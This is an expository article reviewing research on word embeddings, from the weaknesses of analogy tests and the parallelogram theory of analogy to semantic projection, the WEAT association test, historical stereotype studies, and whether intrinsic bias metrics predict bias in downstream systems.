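Real embeddings behave like the toy example. Huber notes in a blog post that in word2vec the word nearest to king − man + woman is "king". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often the nearest word is one of the question words, using skip-gram vectors and the test set from Mikolov's team. With all words allowed, the nearest word was the third word of the question (c) in 93 percent of cases and the second (b) in another 5 percent, so at most 2 percent of answers were correct. With the question words excluded, accuracy was 60 percent.

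To find out how much of that 60 percent came from the offset, Linzen tried methods that don't use it. One used only c and returned its nearest neighbour. It scored 24 percent overall and 70 percent on plurals, because a plural such as "bananas" is usually close to its singular, whatever the direction between them. Another left out only a and returned the word nearest to b + c, which scored 31 percent. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45 percent of the plurals. The offset therefore accounts for roughly half of the overall score, and a much smaller share of the score on plurals.

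Linzen got a similar result by reversing the questions. If a consistent step leads from capitals to countries, the same step backwards should lead from countries to capitals. But accuracy fell from 90 to 53 percent on common capitals, and from 69 to 17 percent on US cities and their states. Some of the second drop is unavoidable, since a state like Illinois has many cities. Across categories, the change in accuracy largely followed the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, with a correlation of 0.72.

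Analogy scores can mislead even when they are used only to compare embeddings. Of the three sets of vectors that Linzen tested, the set trained with a window of two words on each side had the lowest overall score, 53 percent, but beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by the widest margin, 42 points. A wider margin is better evidence of consistent offsets, so ranking the sets by overall score would put the one with the best evidence last.

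The questions are also flawed because they reuse a small set of words. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, noticed that the test set uses only 905 different words, each of which appears in at least two positions. In a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", knowing c is enough to narrow the answer to one or two words in 99.6 percent of cases. Church used these repetitions to reach 98.7 percent accuracy and warned against drawing conclusions from this test set alone. Word2vec did much worse on analogies adapted from the SAT, the American college admission test.

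### Some relations work far better than others

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among four types. Inflection covers grammatical forms of one word, and derivation covers new words built from old ones. Encyclopedic relations are facts about the world, and lexicographic relations are links of meaning such as synonyms and opposites.

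Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested GloVe vectors on the 98,000 BATS questions. The table gives the accuracy of the offset method with and without the exclusion rule. The last column gives the accuracy of LRCos, an alternative that learns from many examples.

| Relation type | Example | Offset method, question words excluded | Offset method, all words allowed | LRCos, question words excluded |
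|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students | 59.5% | 10.5% | 77.9% |
| Derivation | create : recreate | 8.2% | 0.3% | 29.0% |
| Encyclopedic | Athens : Greece | 26.3% | 10.8% | 45.1% |
| Lexicographic | sofa : couch | 10.2% | 2.1% | 25.2% |
| All | | 26.1% | 6.0% | 44.3% |

The offset method mostly succeeds when the answer is already close to c, the third word in the analogy. Accuracy was 1.3 percent when the cosine between c and the right answer was below 0.1, 17.3 percent when it was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 85.5 percent when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. Inflected forms of a word appear in similar contexts and so tend to be close, which helps explain why the method scores well on them. But no embedding can keep every word close to its synonyms, opposites, parts, colours and derived forms at once. Rogers and colleagues conclude that a score partly measures whether the test's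 designers happened to choose relations that the embedding keeps close.

The offsets are also less regular than the king–queen example suggests. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten other pairs of verbs with and without "re-". Only apply–reapply worked. Tell–retell gave "betrothed", acquire–reacquire gave "fiancée", and several others gave "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so closeness can't explain the different results, and the offsets themselves must have differed. Gender may be unusually regular. Huber describes a 2017 study by Finley and colleagues in which the method did badly on relations of word meaning, with the notable exception of male–female pairs.

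A relation can be present in the vectors even when its analogy score is low. The exclusion rule sometimes forbids the right answer, as in snow : white :: sugar : ?, where the answer is also "white". LRCos also recovers much more from the same vectors. It trains a classifier on examples of the kind of word wanted, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", then looks for the word closest to "king" that belongs to that class. Its overall accuracy hardly changes when the question words are allowed as answers (44.7 percent). Many of these relations are therefore readable from the vectors even though a single offset doesn't capture them. The comparison isn't quite even, because LRCos learns from a set of pairs while the offset method gets one. LRCos also works only when the answers form a coherent class.

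### Man is to doctor as woman is to what?

The exclusion rule also shaped some well-known claims about bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to pick out stereotyped analogies and gave them doctor : man :: nurse : woman as an example. Many others have since cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as proof that embeddings absorb prejudice.

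Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, objected that the usual software could not have produced the unbiased answer. "Doctor" is one of the question words, so the program can't return it, wherever the vectors lie. They changed the code to allow all words and reran the queries on Google's word2vec vectors:

| Question | Question words excluded | All words allowed |
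|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The analogy he : doctor :: she : ? returns "nurse", but only with those pronouns. With "man" and "woman", the answer is "gynecologist", which may reflect who the patients are rather than a stereotype about who the doctors are. Similarly, man : doctor :: dog : ? returns "veterinarian", a doctor who treats dogs.

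However, the right-hand column doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the exclusion rule, the offset method returns one of the words in the question most of the time, so it would probably return "doctor" for a biased embedding too. On Mikolov's test set, accuracy fell from 74 to 21 percent when Nissim and colleagues removed the rule. They accept, based on other kinds of evidence, that embeddings contain human biases, and argue only that analogies are a poor way to detect them.

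They also object that readers can't see some of the choices behind the results. Bolukbasi's team used a separate method to find analogies, looking for pairs of words that differ in the same direction as a given pair and lie within a set distance of each other. Depending on that distance and the size of the vocabulary, the method completed the doctor question with "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist". The team's original vocabulary included only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist", ranked 51,839th. Researchers also choose which answers to report. Manzini and colleagues accidentally asked the reverse of the question they intended and still reported an answer that seemed to confirm the bias they expected. An analogy is weak evidence of a bias if its reverse can also count as evidence of the same bias.

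### Measuring whether the offsets are parallel

These criticisms could mean either that the test is bad or that the regularities are absent. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) tried to find out which by measuring the offsets directly.

Some algebra shows why the test without exclusions is so hard to pass. Suppose that every vector has length 1 and that d is the right answer. The sum b − a + c has a larger dot product with d than with c only if

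(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − c · d

The right side is half the squared length of the step d − c. If the two steps are equally long, the inequality holds only when the cosine between them is above 0.5. Fournier and colleagues found that steps in word2vec have similar lengths, but the average cosine between them was only 0.295 for inflection and lower for the other three types of relation in BATS. The sum missed in the toy example because one step was too short, but in real embeddings it usually misses because the steps are not parallel enough.

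An average cosine of 0.295 might still reflect a real regularity, since unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have cosines near zero. But the average can also be positive just because the two groups of words are in different regions. If France is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1), Paris at (5, 0) and Beijing at (5, 1), the steps from each country to its capital are exactly parallel. If we pair the countries with the wrong capitals, the steps are (5, 1) and (5, −1), and their cosine is still 0.92, because all the countries are on one side and all the capitals on the other. Moving along the shared direction would take you from the countries to the capitals, but not specifically from France to Paris.

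Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs with shuffled ones from the same relation. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two steps between true pairs are more parallel than two steps between shuffled pairs. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For word2vec they found:

| Relation type | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
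|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For inflection, this is good evidence of a consistent direction, and it doesn't depend on the exclusion rule or on how close the answer is to c. Derivational pairs also score fairly well, although word2vec solves only 15.8 percent of derivational analogies on the standard test. But most of the apparent agreement among encyclopedic pairs remains after shuffling, so it comes from the general positions of the two groups of words.

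The standard analogy test can also hide regularity. Numberbatch, an embedding built from text and a database of common knowledge, solved 36 percent of the inflection analogies, against 68.6 percent for word2vec. But its pairing consistency was higher than word2vec's, at 0.924, and it scored best on all four relation types. Fournier and colleagues conclude that word embeddings encode linguistic regularities and that researchers should replace the analogy test with direct measurements. Their results support the first conclusion strongly for grammar but only weakly for facts and word meanings.

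### How people complete analogies

In 1973, before parallelograms were used to test word embeddings, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies by completing parallelograms in a mental space. The idea worked well for a small set of animal names. In 2020 Peterson, Chen and Griffiths tested it in *Parallelograms revisited*, using modern embeddings and more than 800 analogy problems, each completed by about 30 people.

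For each problem of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by nearness to b − a + c, as the parallelogram theory suggests, and again by nearness to c alone. When the two rankings disagreed about an answer that people had given, nearness to c placed it higher 53.92 percent of the time in word2vec and 56.76 percent in GloVe. That advantage is small, and the parallelogram did about as well at predicting the most common answer. The result is still awkward for the theory, because nearness to c doesn't depend on the relation between a and b, which the analogy is supposed to be about.

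People completing the analogy a : b :: c : ? in a hurry might just write down a word related to c. Peterson and colleagues therefore asked a separate group to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were. The cosine between the two pairs' offsets predicted these ratings well for pairs such as farmer : tractor, but failed for synonyms and opposites.

Some of the ratings also broke rules that any fixed set of vectors must obey. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but people who saw angry : smile before exhausted : run gave the comparison an average rating of 4.76 out of 7, while people who saw the opposite order gave it 2.36. People who see angry : smile first may think of something angry people are unwilling to do, and exhausted : run fits that pattern. People who see exhausted : run first may think instead that running causes exhaustion, but smiling doesn't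 cause anger. Order made a statistically significant difference in 75 of 500 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance. A static embedding can't represent this effect because it assigns one offset to each pair of words. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that vectors that change with context might do better.

### Language models as a second group of test-takers

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) offered another explanation for these results in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. People may recognize good analogies but not be very good at producing them. If so, human answers would be a poor test of the theory, and language models might provide a better one.

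Six language models answered 846 of Peterson's problems 40 times each. The problems have the form a : b :: c : ?. Then 390 people rated human and model answers to the 588 problems that came from one of the original sources. They scored how similar the relation between c and the answer was to the relation between a and b, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, GPT-5-mini's answers scored 0.18 points higher than people's, o4-mini's 0.17, Qwen3-235B's 0.15, DeepSeek-V3.1's 0.13 and Gemma-3-27B's 0.08, while Qwen3-32B's scored level with people's. For novice : inexperience :: child : ?, for example, models offered "immaturity", which raters preferred to the most common human answer, "youth".

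These differences are small on a seven-point scale, and they come from the weaker human answers. The most common answer to a problem made up 64 percent of human responses and 85 percent of the models' responses, so people gave unusual answers much more often, which raters tended to like less. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did slightly worse. The models' settings may have contributed to the original gap, because the researchers prevented the four open models from choosing the least likely words.

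The evidence for the parallelogram comes from raters' preferences. Liu and colleagues measured the fit of each answer as the cosine between b − a and d − c, where d is the answer given. The larger a model's advantage over people in fit, the larger its advantage in ratings, with a standardized coefficient of about 0.2. Nearness to c gave the models no such advantage. The link between fit and ratings also held among the most common answers, where the models had no overall lead. So the parallelogram may describe what people consider a good analogy better than it describes the answers they write.

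The parallelogram model is far from complete, though. Across individual answers, the correlation between fit and rating was 0.19, so fit accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in ratings. Liu and colleagues also adjusted the GloVe vectors so that a separate set of analogies formed better parallelograms. After this change, the word nearest to b − a + c was the one a person had given 9.8 percent of the time, up from 4.8 percent. Nearness to c still gave human and model answers a better average rank than nearness to b − a + c did, although a few very badly ranked answers had a large effect on that average.

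All of these measurements of fit used GloVe, a table of word vectors separate from the models that produced the answers. When the team repeated the measurement on activations from the four open models, fit predicted the ratings less well, with a coefficient of 0.094 in Gemma-3-27B and about 0.04 or less in the other three, compared with 0.193 in GloVe. So the geometry of one system can help predict which of another system's answers people will like, but this doesn't show that the other system used parallelograms to find them.

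## What do directions in word embeddings say about concepts?

A direction can be informative even when the offset method fails, because ordering words along the direction from "small" to "large" doesn't require the offset to land on a particular word. Psychologists and sociologists have used directions this way to test how closely an embedding, which comes from text alone, matches people's beliefs about the size of animals, the pleasantness of insects or the social class of opera.

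### Ranking animals by size

In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) built a direction that represents size. They subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of the vectors for "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the nine differences. In their method, which they call semantic projection, the position of an animal's word vector along this direction gives the animal's estimated size.

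An invented space with two dimensions shows why the subtraction matters:

small = (4, −2), large = (4, 2), mouse = (4, −1), horse = (2, 1), elephant = (1, 2)

Here large − small = (0, 4), so only the second number counts. The mouse scores −1, the horse 1 and the elephant 2, which is the right order. Projecting the animals onto "large" alone reverses the order, giving 3.1 for the mouse, 2.2 for the horse and 1.8 for the elephant. The first number stands for whatever "large" and "small" have in common, such as being everyday adjectives, and subtraction removes it. Real embeddings behave similarly. When Grand's team used only one end of each line, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.06. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape* (2026) applies the method to models that match text with images. It also subtracts antonyms, because almost all word vectors share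 a component that dominates each of them.

Grand's team tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size and sports by danger. They used nine categories, including clothing and US states, and 17 features, including wetness and religiosity. About 25 people rated the items in each combination on a scale from 0 to 100. The median correlation between these ratings and the items' positions along the feature's direction in GloVe was 0.47, and the correlation was above 0.5 in 25 of the 52 tests. The method put a median of 65 percent of item pairs in the same order as people did, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

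The results varied widely. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors. Gender and danger worked for every category the team tried them on, but intelligence worked only for some. Disagreement among the raters explains little of this variation, since they mostly agreed closely and the team had already dropped four combinations on which they did not. Grand and colleagues suggest that people may rarely write about some properties, or may use many different words for them. For example, first names often appear near "he" or "she", but most sentences that mention a city don't mention its prices.

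A few extreme items, such as whales and mice, could have produced the good results by themselves. To check, the team removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 tests that had clearly succeeded. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because raters also agreed less about the remaining items.

More recent work finds similar directions in the token embeddings of large language models. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compares the positions of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in Google's Gemma 3 models and were somewhat weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

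The 2025 study also found that the directions for different concepts can overlap. For example, words that people rate as soft tend to be words they rate as kind, and the directions for those two scales overlap as well. Three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variation across all 28 scales. They resembled the three that psychologists have found in human ratings since the 1950s: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. The overlap seems to be part of the meaning, because the average correlation with human ratings dropped by about a fifth when the team applied a transformation that separates such directions.

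### An association test for words

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a response with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of an association that people may not state openly, and have used the test to study attitudes to race, gender and age.

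In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with cosines. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w it computes

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

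and then compares the two sets of targets:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose X contains two flowers, Y two insects, A pleasant words and B unpleasant words, with these invented cosines:

| Target word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
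| tulip | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| flea | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

The flowers average 0.20 and the insects −0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.224, so the effect size is 0.40 / 0.224 = 1.79, close to the maximum of 2. To judge whether chance could produce this, the test divides the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words allow only six divisions, and only the real one gives a difference this large, so the probability is 1/6. With 25 flowers and 25 insects there are over 100 trillion divisions, so chance is much easier to rule out.

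WEAT is closely related to semantic projection. If all vectors have length 1, s(w, A, B) equals the dot product of w with the difference between the average of A and the average of B. It therefore measures how far w lies along a line from unpleasant to pleasant. But the effect size only compares the two sets of target words with each other. If every score in the table were 0.40 higher, all four words would lean towards pleasant, including "flea", and the effect size would still be 1.79.

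Caliskan and her co-authors applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, using word lists from the original psychological studies. The embedding showed the same association as people in all eight comparisons:

| Comparison | Effect size, people | Effect size, embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments or weapons, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
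| European American or African American names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names, career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths or arts, male or female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science or arts, male or female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental or physical disease, temporary or permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young or old people's names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns agree in direction, but their sizes are not comparable because the human figures describe variation among people and the embedding figures describe variation among words. The 1.81 for careers doesn't mean that the embedding is more than twice as biased as the people who took the test.

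A variant of the test compares the associations of single words with facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, the association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in the occupation who were women in 2015. For names that both men and women use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

Later studies found similar patterns in other languages and kinds of text. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) measured gender associations in 25 languages and compared them with implicit association test results from 656,636 people. The associations in a language strongly predicted those of its speakers. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) found consistent gender stereotypes in more than 65 million words from children's and adults' conversations, books, films and television.

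### A century of stereotypes

Embeddings trained on old texts can be used to study associations among people who can no longer take a reaction-time test. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century. They measured how much closer each occupation was to words for women than to words for men, and compared the result with US census data. In an embedding of recent news, this measure accounted for half of the variation in the share of women across occupations. The relationship was weaker in the historical embeddings but fairly stable from decade to decade, so a given score meant roughly the same share of women in each. Even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men in every decade from 1910 to 1990.

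The embeddings also reflected changes in how authors described people. The gender associations of adjectives changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other pair of neighbouring decades. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was outside the top hundred by 1990. In 1910, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". In 1990, they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive", which are closer to modern stereotypes of Asian Americans.

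Garg's team checked the ethnic associations against surveys in which Princeton undergraduates had picked traits for Chinese people in 1933, 1951 and 1969. The students' answers accounted for only 15 percent of the variation in the embeddings. Changes in their answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47 percent of the changes in the embeddings, though this comparison used a small set of traits.

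Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, studied how ideas of social class changed. They made a direction for wealth by averaging differences such as rich − poor, and did the same for education, cultivated taste, morality and gender, among others. They first checked the method against a modern survey (described in the paper's 2018 preprint) in which 398 Americans rated 59 words for things such as foods, sports and kinds of music. The survey ratings' correlations with three embeddings were 0.53 to 0.58 for class, 0.76 to 0.90 for gender and 0.27 to 0.75 for race. In both the survey and an embedding of news articles, opera was upper-class and white, while hip hop was working-class and associated with African Americans. They also checked the method against a 1958 survey that rated 349 words on 20 scales. The ratings on every scale correlated positively with an embedding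 of 1950s books, and six of the correlations were above 0.60.

The team then measured the angles between directions in each decade from 1900 to 1999. Most hardly changed, so ideas such as wealth, status and taste kept much the same relation to one another throughout the century. Education was the exception. In the first half of the century, among words equally associated with cultivated taste, those more associated with education tended to be slightly less associated with wealth. By the 1990s this relationship had reversed, and education was the direction closest to wealth in the study.

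Throughout the century, words associated with wealth leaned slightly feminine, although men earned more and owned more. Kozlowski and his co-authors explain that women in books often displayed the money that men had earned. In the first decade, for example, the nouns most associated with wealth included "perfume", "jewels" and "gems".

This result could support three different claims, about the text, the people who wrote it, and a system that uses the vectors, and each claim needs its own evidence. The first is that books use words about wealth and words about women in similar contexts. The second is that the people who wrote them thought of luxury as feminine. The third is that a shopping site that uses these vectors will show jewellery to women and not to men.

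### When the vectors misrepresent the text

A direction in a word embedding most directly reflects the training text, because the text's co-occurrence statistics determine the words' positions. But the way an embedding turns those statistics into vectors can make a direction misleading.

A static embedding has one vector for all the senses of a word. In Garg's embedding of the news, the "occupation" most associated with white surnames was "smith", because Smith is a common white surname. Garg's team left "smith" out of its statistics, along with words such as "conductor", which can refer to trains or music. Kozlowski's team had a similar problem with race, since the difference between "black" and "white" also reflects color, and gave up on tracing race through the century partly for this reason. Using several words for each concept helps. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora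 necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier version of the WEAT paper, explains that it uses sets of words because comparisons between single words with several meanings are noisy.

The closeness of two word vectors can't show whether the words are synonyms or antonyms. "Hot" and "cold" both go with soup, weather and water, so their vectors tend to be close together. In the animal example above, "large" and "small" have a cosine of 0.6. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026), which examines the differences between such vectors, cites several methods for telling antonyms from synonyms, some of which add information from a thesaurus. In semantic projection, the line follows the difference between the vectors of two opposites. Because those vectors are similar, the difference is fairly small, and an error in either vector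 can change the line's direction a lot, which is a good reason to average several pairs.

Researchers choose which word pairs to average, and their choice affects the result. In *Semantic projection*, a 2018 preprint of the 2022 study, Grand, Blank and colleagues compared each of the nine lines for a feature with the average of the other eight. The mean cosine was only 0.533. Lines for different features agreed far less, with a mean cosine of 0.095, but using only huge − tiny would still give a rather different line from using only big − small. Kozlowski's team found that directions built from 10 pairs gave much the same results as directions built from 40. Fewer pairs may be less reliable, as the race direction in their book embedding used only five and had the lowest correlation with the survey, 0.27. In the WEAT study, the same set of European American and African American names gave an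 effect size of 1.50 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with another. Both lists led to the same conclusion, but changing the list might have mattered if the effect had been smaller.

Word frequency distorts measurements of gender bias in word embeddings. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) measured the gender bias of words in Wikipedia as their average cosine similarity with eight male words subtracted from their average cosine similarity with eight female words. Frequent words leaned male. The team then shuffled the corpus, which preserved each word's frequency but destroyed its associations. Frequent words still leaned male in both skip-gram and GloVe vectors, and rare words leaned female in GloVe.

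The measure was therefore detecting a bias in text that had none. Valentini and colleagues think the reason is that embeddings encode how common a word is, as well as what it means. "He" appears 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, so other frequent words may be closer to "he" simply because they are frequent. They also tried a measure based on PMI, which compares how often a word appears near male and female words:

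bias(x) = log [ P(x | female words) / P(x | male words) ]

It did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. It counts only direct co-occurrences, so it misses indirect associations through synonyms.

*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) changed the frequency of individual words while keeping their co-occurrence patterns the same. When "he" became rare enough, every word leaned female in FastText, an embedding method similar to word2vec. Frequency affected both the overall level of gender bias and how words ranked on it, along with estimates of bias about ethnicity and wealth.

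This complicates historical studies. If "she" became more common relative to "he" between two decades, the average bias of occupations could move towards women without any change in how books described them. Garg's comparisons with the census offer some evidence against this explanation, since frequency alone is unlikely to put nurses on the women's side and engineers on the men's. But they support the differences between occupations better than the average trend.

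### From the text to the people who wrote it

Even an accurate measurement of a text may not reveal what its authors believed, because an embedding records which words appear together, not what the sentence says about them. "Whales are fish" and "whales are not fish" both count as a co-occurrence of "whales" and "fish". Grand and colleagues also stress that the vectors have no connection to perception, so the position of "elephant" on the size line comes entirely from other words.

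To separate beliefs from facts, Garg's team took ratings of how strongly people stereotype each occupation as male or female and removed the part that the actual share of women could explain. They did the same for the embedding's gender association with each occupation. The remainders had a correlation of 0.811, so where people's stereotypes differed from the actual workforce, the embedding mostly differed from it in the same way. This is good evidence that the direction reflects beliefs, and a reason not to use it to estimate the share of women in an occupation.

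It is less clear whose beliefs these are. The book corpus that Kozlowski's team used draws on about 6 percent of all books ever published, and they limit their conclusions to a fairly elite "literary public". Garg and colleagues caution that writing from 1910 may not match popular attitudes at the time. A match with the IAT also doesn't show that the text reveals unconscious attitudes. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus* (2019) argues that WEAT mixes implicit bias with openly expressed bias, and so measures neither correctly.

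The correlations also don't establish what causes what. Caliskan's team suggests that people might absorb prejudice simply by learning a language, and proposes ruling this out before looking for more complicated explanations. The results from 25 languages are consistent with that idea, but also with people who already hold a stereotype writing and speaking accordingly.

### What is missing for a claim about a system

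In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview. Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on names from that experiment and found that the European American ones were closer to pleasant words. This fits the idea that employers' associations influenced their decisions. But no program read the résumés, so the comparison assumes, as Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge, that closeness to pleasant words can stand in for an invitation to interview.

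The 2025 study of language models comes closer to testing how a system behaves. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" in a model's token embeddings, and the model became more likely to associate winter with "kind" than with "cruel". So the model's answers depended on the word's position along that direction, at least when the position was deliberately changed. To show that WEAT predicts discrimination in hiring, someone would have to measure the bias in a set of vectors, build a résumé-screening program that uses them, and record which applicants it rejects.

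## Does bias measured in word embeddings predict bias in the systems that use them?

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) measured the bias in many sets of word vectors. They built a program on each set to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech, and recorded how differently the program performed for different groups of people.

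Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had some reason to expect only a weak link between bias in embeddings and bias in the systems that use them. As they note, Faruqui and others had shown in 2016 that an embedding's scores on analogy and word-similarity tests are a poor predictor of how well it works in a finished system. According to a survey they cite, a third of all papers on bias in language technology were about word embeddings. Work on removing bias from embeddings assumed that the systems built on them would become fairer, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this.

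### Making embeddings more and less biased on purpose

The first program did coreference resolution, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. The team tested it on WinoBias, a set of paired sentences that Zhao and others published in 2018. One pair consists of "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she" in place of "he". The pronoun refers to the physician in both, but a program that relies on stereotypes will do better on the first.

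The gap in a program's performance between the two versions is an extrinsic measure of bias. The team measured gaps in precision, the share of a program's positive answers that are right, and in recall, the share of real cases it finds. If a program finds 80 of 100 correct links in the stereotypical sentences and 60 of 100 in the others, the gap in recall is 20 percentage points.

The second program detected hate speech in tweets. The English test compared its performance on tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. One Spanish test compared tweets aimed at women with other tweets, and the other compared tweets aimed at migrants with other tweets. If recall is low, the program leaves abuse of a group online, and if precision is low, it censors harmless tweets.

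Each experiment went like this:

1. Train word2vec or FastText vectors, on Wikipedia for coreference and on tweets for hate speech.
2. Measure their bias with WEAT, the word-association test.
3. Train the program on these vectors without letting it change them, and measure the gap.
4. Make the vectors more or less biased, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Calculate the correlation between WEAT and the gap.

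The team changed the bias either by editing the text before training or by editing the finished vectors. Deleting sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" from the text reduces the bias, and deleting sentences such as "He was a talented housekeeper" increases it. To edit the vectors, the team used an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which can push "she" away from "housekeeper" and pull it towards "analyst", or do the reverse.

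The team needed new word lists for Spanish because almost all the abstract nouns for science and art in the existing translation of WEAT were grammatically feminine, such as *ciencia* and *novela*. Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the team balanced its lists with pairs such as *científico* and *científica*. It also wrote a new test for bias against migrants, which compares names with pleasant and unpleasant words.

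### No reliable correlation

If WEAT were a good guide, every experiment should have shown a clear positive correlation. The results ranged from moderately positive to moderately negative:

| Program and bias | Correlation between WEAT and the gap |
|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with FastText |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall. For recall, moderate and positive when the team edited the vectors, moderate and negative when it edited the text |
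| Spanish hate speech, gender | Never positive. Moderate and negative for precision with FastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | None overall. Positive for recall with FastText when the team edited the text, negative for precision with word2vec |

For English hate speech, WEAT would mislead a developer who relied on it. When the team edited the tweets in a way that lowered WEAT, recall tended to shift in favour of tweets aimed at men, even though a lower score would seem to indicate less bias.

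An invented example shows how the same increase in embedding bias can push different systems in opposite directions. Suppose the first number in a vector tracks abusiveness and the second tracks gender, so that an insult aimed at a woman is (2, 1) and one aimed at a man is (2, −1). A hate-speech detector learns its own weights for the two numbers. With weights (1, 0), it gives both insults a score of 2. With weights (1, 0.5), the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, so it is more likely to miss the insult aimed at the man. With weights (1, −0.5), it is more likely to miss the one aimed at the woman. Doubling the gender numbers makes the embedding more biased, but it has no effect on the first detector and pushes the other two in opposite directions. WEAT can't predict which of these will happen because it is calculated from the vectors, without the detector's weights.

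Something like this may have happened with the unedited English tweets. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women in detectors built on FastText, but 4 points lower in those built on word2vec.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should test applications directly and shouldn't use WEAT to measure progress in removing bias. They still consider WEAT a good tool for studying bias in human texts, which is what most studies in the previous section used it for.

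### Did the two measures concern the same bias?

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that comparisons between bias in embeddings and bias in the systems that use them were often unfair. One WEAT test measures whether maths words are closer to male words and arts words to female words. WinoBias tests whether a program expects physicians to be men and secretaries to be women. Both are about gender, but one concerns school subjects and the other concerns professions, so an embedding could easily have one bias without the other.

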